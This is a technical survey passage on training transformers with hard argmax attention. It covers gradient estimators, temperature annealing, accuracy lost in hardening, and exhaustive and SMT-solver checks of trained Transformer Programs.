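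In one of their tests, a network with 20 ten-way choices in each of two hidden layers completed the lower half of a handwritten digit. They trained it with each estimator and measured the loss with hard choices. The loss was 59.0 with plain Gumbel-softmax, 59.7 with its straight-through variant, 61.8 with ordinary straight-through, and 73.1 with a method that uses only loss values. Training with soft choices thus did not worsen the loss under hard choices in this test.

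Havrylov and Titov (2017) found the opposite in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*. They trained a sender network to describe an image in up to 14 symbols and a receiver network to pick that image out of 128. When they trained with relaxed symbols, switching to real symbols afterwards lowered the success rate by up to 20%. They point out that a blend of symbols can carry much more information than one symbol. The receiver also reads the symbols one after another, so its internal state can develop quite differently with real symbols than with blends. Deep attention networks probably have both problems, since each layer reads what earlier heads selected. Havrylov and Titov switched to the straight-through variant, which uses real symbols throughout.

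They also checked whether its biased direction was useful. A direction $\delta$ is a pseudogradient if it forms an acute angle with the true gradient, so that a small enough step against it lowers the loss. Earlier theory shows that methods using such directions converge to a critical point, given suitable step sizes. Nobody needs to know the full gradient $\nabla J$ to test this, because two evaluations of the loss $J$ at the parameters $u$ are enough:

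$$\frac{J(u + \epsilon\delta) - J(u - \epsilon\delta)}{2\epsilon} \approx \delta \cdot \nabla J(u).$$

Havrylov and Titov reused the same Gumbel noise in both evaluations to reduce random error. After 400 parameter updates, the angle was acute more than 99% of the time.

This is encouraging but limited evidence for attention, because the choices were symbols in a message rather than positions to attend to. Even a direction at 89 degrees to the gradient would pass the test. The test also relies on random noise to make the average loss smooth. If a network always takes the plain argmax, the true gradient with respect to the scores is zero, so the angle is undefined.

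### Why deployment drops the noise

A verifier needs a fixed function, so the deployed network takes the argmax of the scores without noise. In the example, it always selects the first position, although the second was selected in 45% of the training draws. Removing the noise therefore changes the function, even when the network was trained with hard selections.

Lowering the temperature does not remove this difference. As the temperature goes to zero, ordinary softmax approaches argmax, except when scores tie, while Gumbel-softmax approaches a random draw from the softmax probabilities at temperature 1. The temperature affects how much weight goes to the position with the highest noisy score, but not which position that is. If seven of eight positions have equal scores, the eighth must score about 6.5 higher to be drawn 99% of the time.

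Training tends to increase such leads if a wrong selection raises the loss, because the noise keeps causing wrong selections until the lead is large. But if two positions hold equally useful values, training does not tend to separate them.

### ReinMax and later estimators

*Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation* (2023) explains the bias of straight-through by comparing it with methods for solving differential equations. The exact gradient of the average loss depends on how much the loss changes between one selection and another. Straight-through estimates this change from the slope at the sampled selection, as the forward Euler method does. ReinMax, the estimator that the paper proposes, uses the average of the slopes at both ends, as in Heun's method. If $f$ is the loss as a function of the selection vector, and $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the vectors that select positions $i$ and $j$, the approximation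 is

$$f(e_i) - f(e_j) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\nabla f(e_i) + \nabla f(e_j)\big) \cdot (e_i - e_j).$$

Suppose attention selects between the values 0 and 3, the target is 1, and the loss is squared error. The slope of the loss is −2 at output 0 and +4 at output 3, so the average slope is 1. Multiplying this average by the distance of 3 gives a predicted change of 3, which matches the actual increase in loss from 1 to 4. The straight-through estimate from output 0 uses only the slope there and gives −6. The average slope gives the exact change whenever the loss is quadratic in the selection.

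ReinMax needs only the slope at the sampled position, so it does not have to run the network at both ends. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) derives it by summing the approximation over all pairs of positions and regrouping the terms. In the example, ReinMax gives −1.35 for the second score when it draws the first position and +3.30 when it draws the second. The average over draws is +0.743, the exact value.

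Reducing the bias can increase the variance. In this example, the standard deviation is 2.31, compared with 2.22 for straight-through. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) describes the trade-off as much lower bias for higher variance and proposes estimators with less variance.

*Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) identifies the estimators that are exact for every quadratic loss. Each one multiplies the slope at the sampled selection by a matrix that depends on the sample. The exactness requirement determines these matrices uniquely when there are two positions, but allows a family of estimators when there are more. ReinMax at temperature 1 is the only member of that family whose matrices are all symmetric. The paper also derives the member with the smallest norm.

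None of this makes the gradient exact in a deep network. The output of a selection in an early layer passes through ReLUs and further selections before it reaches the loss, so the loss is far from quadratic in that output. The hard-attention systems described here all use older estimators.

*Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation* also recommends a temperature of at least 1 for plain straight-through and at most 1 for the straight-through version of Gumbel-softmax. The best fixed temperature in Havrylov and Titov's search was 1.2, just above the recommended maximum of 1. When they had the network compute its own temperature, results became clearly worse only if they forced it below 1. *Memory Augmented Neural Networks with Wormhole Connections* (Gulcehre, Chandar and Bengio, 2017) also has the network compute its temperature, but with a formula that always keeps it below 1. That network reads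 one memory cell at a time, which amounts to hard attention with a single query.

### Annealing schedules

Temperature annealing lowers the temperature during training, so the weights start smooth and end nearly hard. In one set of experiments, Jang and colleagues used $\tau = \max(0.5, e^{-rt})$ at step $t$, with $r$ equal to 0.0001 or 0.00001. The temperature reaches its floor of 0.5 after about 7,000 or 70,000 steps, respectively. In the digit-completion test, a constant temperature of 1 worked well enough.

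Systems that have to end up fully discrete go much lower:

| System | First temperature | Last temperature | Temperature halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Programs | 3.0 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Discrete Transformer | 10.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Both use geometric schedules, which multiply the temperature by the same factor at each step. On the algorithmic tasks, a Transformer Program trains for about 8,000 steps with a factor of roughly 0.9993, and the temperature is below 0.1 for the last 40% of training. With a linear schedule between the same endpoints, it would be below 0.1 for only the last 3%.

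**Transformer Programs.** Most of the discrete choices in a Transformer Program are in its weights: which variables each head reads as query, key and value, and which single entry in each row of the predicate matrix is 1. Friedman and colleagues use a separate set of trainable scores for each choice to define a probability for each option. At each training step, they draw one relaxed set of weights with Gumbel-softmax and run the batch with it. They also use Gumbel-softmax for the argmax over positions in each attention head. Gradient descent adjusts the trainable scores, so the method learns a probability distribution over programs.

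Hardening keeps the most probable option for each choice and restores the argmax in attention. The resulting program may have been sampled only rarely during training. A head whose variables take eight values involves 11 choices, three for the variables and eight for the rows of the matrix, so 12 such heads involve 132 choices. Even if the most probable option for each choice has a probability of 99%, a random draw selects all 132 of them only 27% of the time.

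Friedman and colleagues suspect that the attention choices are the hardest part to learn. On a sequence-reversal task, training usually found the remaining parts when they set the attention choices by hand to those of a correct solution, but not when the attention choices also had to be learned.

Zhang, Bi and colleagues designed the **Discrete Transformer** in *Weights to Code* (2026) so that short formulas and programs could be extracted from it. Each position stores a list of separate numbers instead of a vector that mixes them. An attention head copies one number from one position, and small feed-forward units combine numbers, usually two at a time. As in Transformer Programs, the network must learn which stored numbers each component reads.

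For both kinds of choice, the network blends two relaxations:

$$p = (1 - \alpha)\, p_{\text{softmax}} + \alpha\, p_{\text{sparsemax}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{10 - \tau}{10 - 0.1}.$$

Both terms use Gumbel noise. Zhang and colleagues take the blend from earlier work on adaptive Transformer Programs. It shifts from softmax to sparsemax as the temperature falls. Most of the shift happens early because $\alpha$ follows the temperature, which falls fastest at the start. Sparsemax makes up 69% of the blend after a quarter of training and 91% after half.

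At a positive temperature $\tau$, sparsemax gives all the weight to the position with the highest noisy score if that score leads by at least $\tau$. At the final temperature of 0.1, replacing sparsemax with argmax therefore changes nothing wherever the noisy lead is at least 0.1, although removing the noise can still change which position scores highest.

Zhang and colleagues tracked the difference between the loss with hard choices and the loss with soft ones during training. The soft loss fell first. The difference fell somewhat later, at about the time the network settled on which numbers to read. A low soft loss in the middle of training therefore doesn't show that the network is ready for hardening. Measuring the hard loss directly takes only one extra forward pass.

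Slower annealing helped an oversized network with four layers, four heads and four feed-forward units per layer. On the task of predicting a spring's motion, lengthening the schedule from 25 to 50 epochs (passes through the training data) reduced the training loss from 0.0037 to 0.0000024, and 100 epochs reduced it to 0.0000004. Zhang and colleagues explain that training needs time to select among redundant components. The longer training itself may account for part of the gain.

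### Score gaps and the effect of hardening

Whether a final temperature is low enough depends on the score gap. Suppose the highest of $n$ scores leads all others by at least $g$. Dividing the scores by the temperature $\tau$ turns this lead into $g/\tau$, so Ataei's bound for a single head implies that the total weight outside the winner is at most

$$(n - 1)\, e^{-g/\tau}.$$

With eight positions, a gap of 0.5 between the top two scores and a temperature of 0.1, the softmax weight outside the top-scoring position is at most $7e^{-5}$, or about 0.047. Hardening moves that weight to the top-scoring position, so if the values differ by at most 10, the head's output changes by at most about 0.47.

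Smaller gaps are a different matter. The next table gives the exact weight outside the winner for eight positions when the other seven all trail by the same gap:

| Score gap | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.045 | less than 0.000001 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.0003 |
| 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.72 |

At a gap of 0.01, the winner gets less than half of the weight even at the lower temperature. The soft head outputs something close to an average of all eight values, while the hard head outputs one of them. The later layers were trained on the average, so the hard head gives them an input that rarely or never occurred in training.

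Annealing ordinary softmax does not reliably prevent this, because gradient descent can shrink the gap between scores along with the temperature. Suppose two positions have values 0 and 1, and the best output for the rest of the network is 0.3. The soft head produces 0.3 when the first score leads by about $0.85\tau$, which is 0.085 at temperature 0.1 and 0.0085 at temperature 0.01. The soft loss can therefore stay at its minimum at every temperature, but replacing softmax with argmax still changes the output from 0.3 to 0.

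Gumbel noise makes it much harder for a head to blend positions by keeping their scores close. At temperature 0.01, two positions with equal scores both get more than 5% of the weight in only about 1.5% of draws. The head can no longer hold a steady blend, so the loss rises unless the network learns a solution that works when the head selects a single position. With the noise, however, the gap between the top score and the others must be large compared with 1, so that the noise rarely changes the winner.

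The design of Transformer Programs determines many of the gaps. If the weights in their closest-match rule fall in equal steps, the scores of two matches at neighbouring distances differ by $1/N$ for sequences of length $N$. Ignoring the noise, the bound at the final temperature of 0.01 is 0.00003 for length 8 and 0.03 for length 16. At length 100 the gap is 0.01, and the bound is useless. Longer sequences would need a lower final temperature or weights that fall more steeply.

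Errors also pass from layer to layer. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* bounds this for average-hard transformers. If the inputs to a layer of the soft and hard models differ by at most a small $\epsilon$, their outputs differ by at most

$$K x \left( n e^{-g/\tau} + \frac{x}{\tau}\, \epsilon \right),$$

where $x$ is the largest input entry (or 1 if that is larger) and $K$ depends on the network's weights. The first term is the new error from replacing argmax with softmax. The second is the error from earlier layers, and it grows as the temperature falls, because a sharper softmax reacts more strongly to a change in its scores. A low enough temperature still makes the total small, since the exponential shrinks much faster than $1/\tau$ grows.

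That guarantee requires the smallest gap to be positive. It is positive for strings of a fixed length, because there are finitely many of them, but not for a continuous set of inputs on which the highest-scoring position changes. No final temperature makes the soft and hard models agree everywhere on such a set. Measuring gaps on test data can predict how often hardening will change an output on that data, but it proves nothing about other inputs.

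### Training from loss values alone

REINFORCE, also known as the score-function estimator, samples a selection and uses only the resulting loss:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[L]}{\partial s} = \mathbb{E}\left[(L - b)\, \frac{\partial \log p_{\text{selected}}}{\partial s}\right].$$

Selections that lead to a loss below the baseline $b$, such as a running average, become more probable, and the others less probable. The estimate is unbiased as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the selection. It doesn't need the slope of the loss, so it works even if later parts of the network have no useful gradient.

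The weakness of REINFORCE is the high variance of its gradient estimates. The earlier example network with 16 positions makes 128 selections per input, and a single loss value is the only feedback on all of them. In Havrylov and Titov's game, REINFORCE usually took about five times as many updates to converge as straight-through Gumbel-softmax. REINFORCE did better only when messages had a single symbol, perhaps because bias matters more than variance when there is only one choice to learn.

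When Gulcehre and colleagues trained memory reads with REINFORCE, they also found that early in training the network could lower its loss by relying on its internal state instead of the memory. REINFORCE then rewarded whichever cells the network happened to have read. They fixed this by basing the reward on a separate prediction that could use only the current input and the cell just read. In a transformer, a residual connection carries each position's vector past the attention step, so the network could similarly lower its loss without relying on what attention selects.

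Gradient-free search changes the discrete choices directly and keeps changes that lower the loss, as in program synthesis by local search. It evaluates the hard model from the start, so it needs no hardening step. The number of options makes this search difficult. A single first-layer head of a Transformer Program with eight-valued variables has $8^8$ predicate matrices and eight ways to choose its query, key and value variables, which gives about 134 million settings. Every additional head multiplies that number.

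## Accuracy and training stability of networks deployed with hard attention

A network deployed with argmax attention can be less accurate than a standard transformer for three reasons. The architecture may be unable to express a good solution, training may fail to find a solution that exists, or training may find a good soft model that loses accuracy when hardened. Each problem needs a different remedy, but a single accuracy figure is rarely enough to identify the cause. Accuracy also depends on whether it is measured on the soft model, the hard model or a program extracted from the hard model. In one addition experiment, the soft version of a network scored 90.50% and its extracted version scored 14.16%.

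### Translation with hard attention in the decoder

The largest models here come from a 2020 study of machine translation. A translation transformer has an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation one token at a time. The decoder attends to its own earlier output (self-attention) and to the encoder's output (cross-attention). Xu and colleagues made both kinds of decoder attention hard and kept softmax in the encoder. They trained with sampled hard selections and translated with argmax, so their scores belong to the hard model. On the WMT 14 news tests, a standard benchmark, the BLEU scores were:

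| Model and language pair | Standard transformer | Hard decoder attention |
|---|---|---|
| Base, English to German | 27.55 | 27.73 |
| Base, English to French | 39.54 | 39.39 |
| Big, English to German | 28.63 | 28.42 |
| Big, English to French | 41.52 | 41.81 |

The Base model was also tested on twelve translation directions from WMT 17, with training sets of 0.2 to 52 million sentence pairs. The average score fell from 22.00 to 21.96 for translation out of English and from 25.31 to 25.20 for translation into English. The largest loss was 0.26 points, for Czech to English, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

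Results changed when the encoder became hard too:

| Hard attention in (Base, English to German) | BLEU | Sentences per second |
|---|---|---|
| No layers | 27.55 | 150 |
| Decoder cross-attention | 27.59 | 188 |
| All decoder attention | 27.73 | 215 |
| All decoder and encoder attention | 26.60 | 219 |

Hard decoder attention made translation 1.43 times as fast, because argmax is faster than softmax and copying one value is faster than averaging many. Computing the scores takes the same time either way. In a separate timing of the attention operations, choosing the weights took 2.1 seconds instead of 6.2, and combining the values took 2.9 seconds instead of 12.3.

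The last row matters most for exact verification because only that model has no softmax left in its attention. It lost 0.95 BLEU and was barely faster than the model with a soft encoder. Xu and colleagues suggest two explanations for the drop in BLEU. The encoder gets its gradient only through the decoder's cross-attention, so hard selections may make it especially difficult to train. Or the encoder may need to read more positions than it has heads, which hard attention does not allow within one layer. Their experiments do not distinguish the first explanation, a failure of optimization, from the second, a limit on expressive power.

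They did isolate the effect of hardening in the decoder. The normally trained model fell from 27.55 to 26.30 when they switched its decoder attention to argmax. The model trained with hard selections scored 27.73 with argmax and 27.80 with softmax. The loss in the decoder therefore came from the mismatch between training and deployment, not from attending to one position per head.

### Transformer Programs and standard transformers

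Friedman and colleagues (2023) also reported results for hard models, so the equivalent Python programs should score the same. For each task, they trained networks of eight sizes from five random starting points and reported the test score of the network that did best on separate validation data. Most tasks used sequences of up to eight tokens, and the bracket tasks used up to 16.

Transformer Programs got more than 99% of output tokens right on five of seven tasks: reversing, sorting, counting symbols (histogram) and checking brackets of one or two types. They scored 98.40% on double histogram, which asks how many different symbols occur as often as the current one, and 75.69% on ranking symbols by frequency. Standard transformers did better on all but the two histogram tasks, perhaps because Transformer Programs have heads designed for counting. Both became less accurate with longer sequences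 and larger vocabularies, but Transformer Programs deteriorated faster. With 16 symbols and sequences of up to 16 tokens, the gap exceeded 50 percentage points on the worst task.

The language results look better:

| Task | Baseline without context or word order | Standard transformer | Transformer Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names in news text (F1) | 66.2 | 70.5 | 76.1 |
| Type of question (accuracy) | 74.8 | 88.6 | 85.6 |
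| Positive or negative film review (accuracy) | 77.8 | 77.2 | 77.9 |
| Subjective or objective sentence (accuracy) | 92.6 | 92.3 | 93.0 |
| News topic (accuracy) | 89.6 | 91.7 | 90.8 |

F1 combines the share of reported names that are correct with the share of real names that the model finds. On film reviews and subjectivity, a baseline that uses only which words occur does about as well as either network, so these tasks are a poor test of attention. Context helps most in classifying questions by type, where the Transformer Program was three points behind the standard transformer. It beat the standard transformer at finding names, but both were small networks that started from ready-made word vectors and lacked the extensive pretraining of a modern language model.

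### Complete answers and differences between runs

Token accuracy is a generous measure for algorithmic tasks, where one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. Lee and colleagues therefore also measured sequence accuracy, the share of examples in which every scored token is correct. They trained 2,160 Transformer Programs: 48 sizes and five random seeds for each of nine tasks. The inputs were short, with at most seven symbols for counting and two digits per number for addition. The table shows the selected best model for each task, evaluated with hard choices:

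| Task | Token accuracy | Sequence accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 75.12% | 2.73% |
| Frequency ranking | 82.89% | 16.45% |
| Addition with hints | 91.52% | 39.66% |
| Brackets, two types | 99.35% | 95.75% |
| Double histogram | 98.41% | 97.45% |
| Brackets, one type | 99.89% | 98.60% |
| Reversal | 99.96% | 99.79% |
| Sorting | 100% | 100% |
| Histogram | 100% | 100% |

Addition with hints places a letter before each digit to mark its position in the number.

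The scoring explains part of the large gap for addition. The output has as many positions as the input, and the scorer counts the filler symbols after the answer. For 19 + 22, it checks five positions: the two digits of 41 and three fillers. A network that gets the fillers and only one digit right has a token accuracy of 80% on this example, although its answer is wrong.

These are the best models, and other seeds often did much worse. Sequence accuracy ranged from 32.0% to 97.5% on double histogram, from 24.0% to 39.7% on addition with hints, and from 6.7% to 19.1% on frequency ranking. On addition, three of the five seeds got no complete answers right. The table does not show the frequency ranking seed that reached 19.1% because Lee and colleagues selected the model by token accuracy.

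Zhang and colleagues got much higher scores with the Discrete Transformer, but on different tasks and with a million training examples instead of about 20,000. Their scores are for extracted programs. On 24 tasks with whole-number answers, such as adding the last two inputs or computing the parity of a bit string, 20 programs had an accuracy of 1.00 after rounding. The exceptions were adding binary numbers (0.99), checking brackets (0.98), dividing by three (0.67) and simulating motion in a magnetic field (0.02). On five further tasks with continuous values, the typical error was below 0.01.

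The benchmark favoured the method because it left out rules that the formula search could not express. Extraction is also less direct than for Transformer Programs. It classifies each attention head by its typical behaviour, such as always reading the previous position, and fits a formula to the inputs and outputs of each feed-forward unit, so the extracted program only approximates the hard network. When the program fails, as in the magnetic-field task, its accuracy alone does not show whether training, hardening or extraction was responsible.

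### Losses on the way to discrete choices

Lee and colleagues measured the effect of hardening directly in their addition experiment. They saved a network after 71 of 500 epochs, when its soft version had a sequence accuracy of 90.50%. The program they extracted from the same parameters got all answer digits right in only 14.16% of 5,000 examples. The two scores use different rules, but this doesn't explain the drop, because the program's rule ignores fillers and is therefore more lenient.

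Timing probably explains much of the accuracy loss. Under the default annealing schedule, the temperature at epoch 71 would still have been about 1.3, far above the final 0.01, so the network was still blending many options. By epoch 500, the run had reached 56.12% accuracy. Annealing thus recovered much of the accuracy that early extraction would have lost, but the final network was still 34 percentage points below the peak with soft attention.

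Double histogram shows the same problem more clearly. After a change to the training data, all five seeds reached soft sequence accuracies above 99.89%, but their final scores at the end of annealing were 32.01%, 77.28%, 92.10%, 96.90% and 100.00%. One seed kept a perfect score on the test sample, so the architecture can evidently express a solution. Since the soft model also trained successfully in every run, the accuracy drops in the other four must come from the transition to discrete choices, either during annealing or in the final hardening step.

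Soft accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which network to deploy. In a set of addition runs, the seed with the best final score, 69.60%, did not have the highest peak soft accuracy.

These figures overstate how much argmax attention alone reduces accuracy. Hardening a Transformer Program also fixes which variables each component reads and the rule each head uses to match queries to keys, and any of these choices can break the computation. In an ordinary transformer, hardening changes only the attention weights. The closest measurement for that case is the drop of 1.25 BLEU in the translation decoder.

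Replacing softmax with hard attention can leave a network's output unchanged. Softmax implementations usually subtract the highest score before they compute exponentials, so the highest-scoring position gets $e^0 = 1$. In 32-bit arithmetic, the exponential of anything below about −104 rounds to zero. If every other position trails by more than that, softmax gives the top position a weight of exactly 1 and all others exactly 0. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) uses a gap of 256 to prove bit-for-bit equality for a transformer with hand-constructed weights. The proof assumes a single top position and a particular way of computing softmax, which the faster fused attention implementations do not necessarily follow. *The Transformer Cookbook* makes the same rounding argument for average-hard attention, where positions tied for the highest score get equal weights.

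At a temperature of 0.01, a gap of about 1.04 between the original scores is enough. Nothing in ordinary training guarantees such a gap.

### Limited expressive power or failed optimization

One can tell these two apart by checking whether the architecture contains a correct solution and then how much help training needs to find it. Friedman and colleagues did this for the task of reversing sequences of up to 16 tokens. The known solution has two layers with one head each. The first head finds the end marker, which gives the sequence length. A feed-forward unit then computes the mirror-image position, and the second head copies the token from there.

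They set parts of this solution by hand and trained the rest, including the internal weights of the feed-forward unit and the classifier, which always started at random. Each experiment used three seeds, and the token accuracies belong to the resulting hard programs:

| Choices left to training | Accuracy of the three runs |
|---|---|
| All choices | 23.2%, 23.6%, 24.1% |
| None | 99.9%, 99.9%, 80.8% |
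| Variables that the first head reads | 35.5%, 44.1%, 41.8% |
| What the first head looks for | 99.1%, 83.9%, 78.2% |
| Variables that the feed-forward unit reads | 95.1%, 94.1%, 95.3% |
| Variables that the second head reads | 17.1%, 13.7%, 20.2% |
| What the second head looks for | 37.9%, 40.3%, 18.5% |

Limited expressive power cannot explain the first row, because the same architecture reaches 99.9% with the right attention choices. The other rows mostly support the suspicion that the attention choices are the hardest part to learn. The fourth row is an exception, perhaps because the first head only has to find one marker. The table gives no soft accuracies, so it cannot be used to distinguish failed optimization from accuracy lost in hardening. The double histogram runs include both soft and final scores, which makes this distinction possible.

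When Friedman and colleagues removed all numerical components, including the counting heads, accuracy fell from 100% to 83.20% on histogram, from 98.40% to 55.89% on double histogram, and from 75.69% to 64.13% on frequency ranking. Accuracy on sorting, reversal and the bracket tasks hardly changed. This suggests that heads that copy from one position lack the expressive power to substitute well for counting heads, although some of the drop could also come from harder training.

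The Discrete Transformer shows a sharper threshold. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of layers, heads and feed-forward units on three tasks:

- To add the last two inputs, the network needs an attention head. Without one, all three seeds failed, and with one, all three succeeded.
- To predict the motion of a spring, a one-layer network with one head failed on every seed, and with two heads it always succeeded.
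- The parity of the last two bits also required a feed-forward unit.

Above these thresholds, every configuration succeeded on all three seeds, up to four layers with eight heads and eight units each. This abrupt change suggests that the smaller networks could not express a solution.

In another test, Zhang and colleagues trained networks to compute the parity of the last three bits. A network whose units read two numbers each had an error of 0.469, close to that of always guessing 0.5, while one with three inputs per unit had an error of nearly zero. They attribute this to an interaction among three inputs, but the failure probably doesn't reflect a limit on expressive power. Two-input units can compute the parity of two bits in the first layer and combine the result with the third bit in the second. The network had two layers, so training or extraction must have missed this solution.

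Lee and colleagues' hand-written programs for brackets use six layers, but the networks in their main experiment had at most four, so they also trained six-layer networks. With one bracket type, the best of five seeds reached 97.55%, below the 98.60% of the selected four-layer network. With two types, the best seed reached 96.50%, slightly above the earlier 95.75%, but the other four scored between 81.90% and 91.70%. More depth was evidently not enough, though this does not quite rule out limited expressive power, because the hand-written solution also needs large enough lookup tables.

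The cause of the low scores on frequency ranking is unclear. The hand-written program for that task needs a lookup table with many inputs, while the trained networks had only two-input tables. The networks might combine several small tables instead, but nobody has shown that a network of the trained size can represent a correct solution.

### Changes to the training method

Lee and colleagues tested several proposed improvements on five seeds each. The scores are final token accuracies:

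| Task and training method | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, comparison method | 91.61% | 89.48–94.22% |
| Addition, position coupling | 90.87% | 89.46–91.75% |
| Addition, entropy penalty and longer training | 93.03% | 90.34–96.98% |
| Frequency ranking, comparison method | 81.78% | 80.90–82.40% |
| Frequency ranking, more data | 69.16% | 68.01–70.11% |
| Frequency ranking, Adaptive Transformer Programs | 64.98% | 60.13–68.91% |
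| Frequency ranking, cyclic temperature | 55.38% | 47.63–59.33% |

Position coupling gives corresponding digits of the two numbers the same position label. An entropy penalty discourages the network from spreading probability over many options, so that hardening changes the network less. In the run with this penalty, three seeds improved and two got worse, including the strongest. That run also trained for 500 epochs instead of 250 and used more data, so the average gain of 1.4 points may not be due to the penalty.

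A cyclic schedule raises the temperature again after each decrease, which could let a network recover from a bad early choice. With three cycles and a starting temperature of 2 instead of 3, accuracy fell by 26 points, but the comparison did not separate the effect of the schedule from that of the data. More data also made frequency ranking worse. Too few updates cannot be the reason, because the larger data set gave the network about 2.5 times as many over the same number of epochs.

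The result for Adaptive Transformer Programs contradicts the original paper. *Adaptive Transformer Programs* (Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, 2025) reported that three changes to the method raised accuracy from 66.78% to 91.81% on double histogram and from 76.44% to 80.80% on frequency ranking. It introduced the gradual shift from softmax to sparsemax that the Discrete Transformer later adopted, let each head mix its matching rule with real-valued scores, and added position information to the values that counting heads sum.

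The first gain depends on a weak baseline. On double histogram, Friedman and colleagues reached 98.40% with the original method, higher than the 91.81% that Lai-Dang and colleagues reached with the improved one. Lai-Dang and colleagues trained on 10,000 examples instead of 16,000, which may account for some of the difference. On the five language tasks, their method was slightly more accurate than their own Transformer Program baseline for film reviews and slightly less accurate for the other four. It produced shorter programs, with 827 lines instead of 5,520 for question types.

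The frequency-ranking tests also suggest that the annealing change was not the main source of improvement. On its own, it lowered accuracy from 76.44% to 73.61%. Accuracy was 78.62% with the two attention changes alone and 80.80% with all three changes. The attention changes make the network more expressive, so the gain does not show that optimization became easier.

It is unclear whether these accuracies were measured on soft models, hard models or extracted programs. A learned gate between 0 and 1 mixes the two kinds of attention, so a head can blend two positions even if each kind selects only one. The accuracies are results for argmax attention only if the gate is also exactly 0 or 1.

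When Lee and colleagues reimplemented the method, every seed scored at least 12 points below every seed of the comparison method. They used larger networks and a slightly different version of the task, and their implementation may differ in details that matter. The original gains may therefore still be real, but they do not seem robust.

### Changes to the training data

Changing the training examples improved accuracy more than changing the training procedure. For addition, Lee and colleagues adjusted how often each combination of one-digit and two-digit numbers appeared, so that 55% of examples added two two-digit numbers. Sequence accuracy rose from 2.73% to 58.48% for plain addition and from 39.66% to 65.20% for addition with hints. The number of layers, heads and feed-forward units stayed the same, but Lee and colleagues also requested 50,000 examples instead of 20,000 and let the plain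 addition network store more values per variable. With more heads and different training times, the best networks reached 76.30% for plain addition and 84.22% with hints.

The frequency-ranking score also rose, from 16.45% to 57.60%, after more examples with tied frequencies were added, but the second score comes from the soft model and a different test set. It therefore does not measure how accurate the deployed network would be.

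On the double histogram task, new data raised the best final score from 97.45% to 100%, but the worst seed's score stayed at 32%. The data evidently helped the soft models learn the task without making the switch to discrete choices reliable.

Histogram is the only task where adding training data worked for every seed. The original training set contained few or no inputs in which a symbol occurred six or seven times. After Lee and colleagues added such inputs, all five hard-attention models were correct on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven symbols.

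The same idea failed for sorting. Five hard-attention models trained on ordinary data made between 4 and 20 errors on the 19,530 possible inputs, with an average of 11. When 45% of the training examples contained many copies of one symbol, the average rose to 48 errors. With a 30% share, it rose to 230. The extra examples seem to have displaced other inputs that the network needed in training.

Lee and colleagues then kept a varied base of ordinary examples and added difficult ones. One seed made no errors, but another made 68, and the average of 15 was still higher than with ordinary training. When they raised the share of difficult examples from 30% to 50%, the seed that had made no errors made 14. In about 30 attempts to repair sorting, they found one network that sorted every input correctly.

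## Trained networks whose hard selections have been checked

The simplest exact check of a small network is to run it on every allowed input, as Lee and colleagues did with their sorting networks. They also checked trained Transformer Programs with an SMT solver, which could in principle cover far more inputs than anyone can run. Their results are the best available evidence on whether a solver is worth using for learned hard attention. The other published checks cover attention rules that a researcher installed by hand and networks simple enough to write out as a finite table.

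### The solver check, step by step

The solver check uses TransformerProgramVerification, a tool released on GitHub in 2025 that translates a trained Transformer Program into formulas for Z3. Each query covers one trained program and one input length:

1. The tool rebuilds the hard model from its saved weights and turns each operation, including the classifier, into constraints.
2. The query fixes the number of positions, the allowed symbols and the places of the start and end markers.
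3. It asserts that the answer violates the specification.
4. Z3 searches for an input that satisfies all of these constraints.
5. If Z3 finds one, the extracted Python program runs on it. A wrong answer confirms the counterexample. After a correct answer, the tool excludes that input and Z3 searches again, up to twenty times.

In the histogram task, the program must state at each position how often that position's symbol occurs. If $x_1, \dots, x_m$ are the symbols and $y_1, \dots, y_m$ the program's answers, step 3 asserts that for some position $i$

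$$y_i \ne \big|\{\,j : x_j = x_i\,\}\big|.$$

If Z3 shows that the constraints have no solution, no input of that length violates the encoded specification. A timeout, an "unknown" result or twenty false counterexamples leave the question open.

Replay cannot detect an encoding that wrongly excludes inputs, so a proof depends on a correct translation of the program. Running the program on every input requires no translation.

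The specification can also be too weak. For frequency ranking, the tool checks that the answer lists every symbol once and that the frequencies never increase along the list. It does not check that tied symbols keep their order of first appearance, so on the input 0, 1 the wrong answer 1, 0 would pass. A violation of this specification is still a real error, but a proof that the program meets it would not show that the program ranks correctly.

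*Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) has a similar title but verifies programs in C-RASP, a small language for describing what transformers can compute. It finds those programs by local search rather than by training a network.

### Errors behind perfect test scores

Two of the programs that Lee and colleagues checked had answered every example in their test samples correctly and still turned out to be wrong. The table shows one failure from each of five programs, all confirmed in Python:

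| Task | Complete answers correct in the test sample | Input | Program's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100% | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 6 at every position | 7 at every position |
| Sorting | 100% | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| Reversal | 99.79% | 3, 1, 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 1, 3 |
| Addition with hints | 84.22% | 9 + 99 | 107 | 108 |
| Addition | 76.30% | 19 + 22 | 31 | 41 |

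The histogram error came from the classifier, not from attention. In the extracted code, a head selects every position holding a 4 and correctly counts seven of them. But the classifier takes its possible answers from the training data, which contained no example with the answer seven, so its labels stop at six and the model could not have answered correctly with any setting of the attention heads.

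The missing label does not explain every histogram error. Lee and colleagues ran a second network of the same size, trained from a different seed, on all strings of one to seven symbols over an alphabet of six. There are $6 + 6^2 + \dots + 6^7 = 335{,}922$ of them, and the network got 42 wrong. Six were the strings that repeat one symbol seven times, which need the missing label. The other 36 were among the 216 strings in which some symbol occurs exactly six times, although six was one of the available labels.

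A test sample can easily miss errors this rare. A random sample of 2,000 of the 335,922 strings would contain none of the 42 about 78% of the time.

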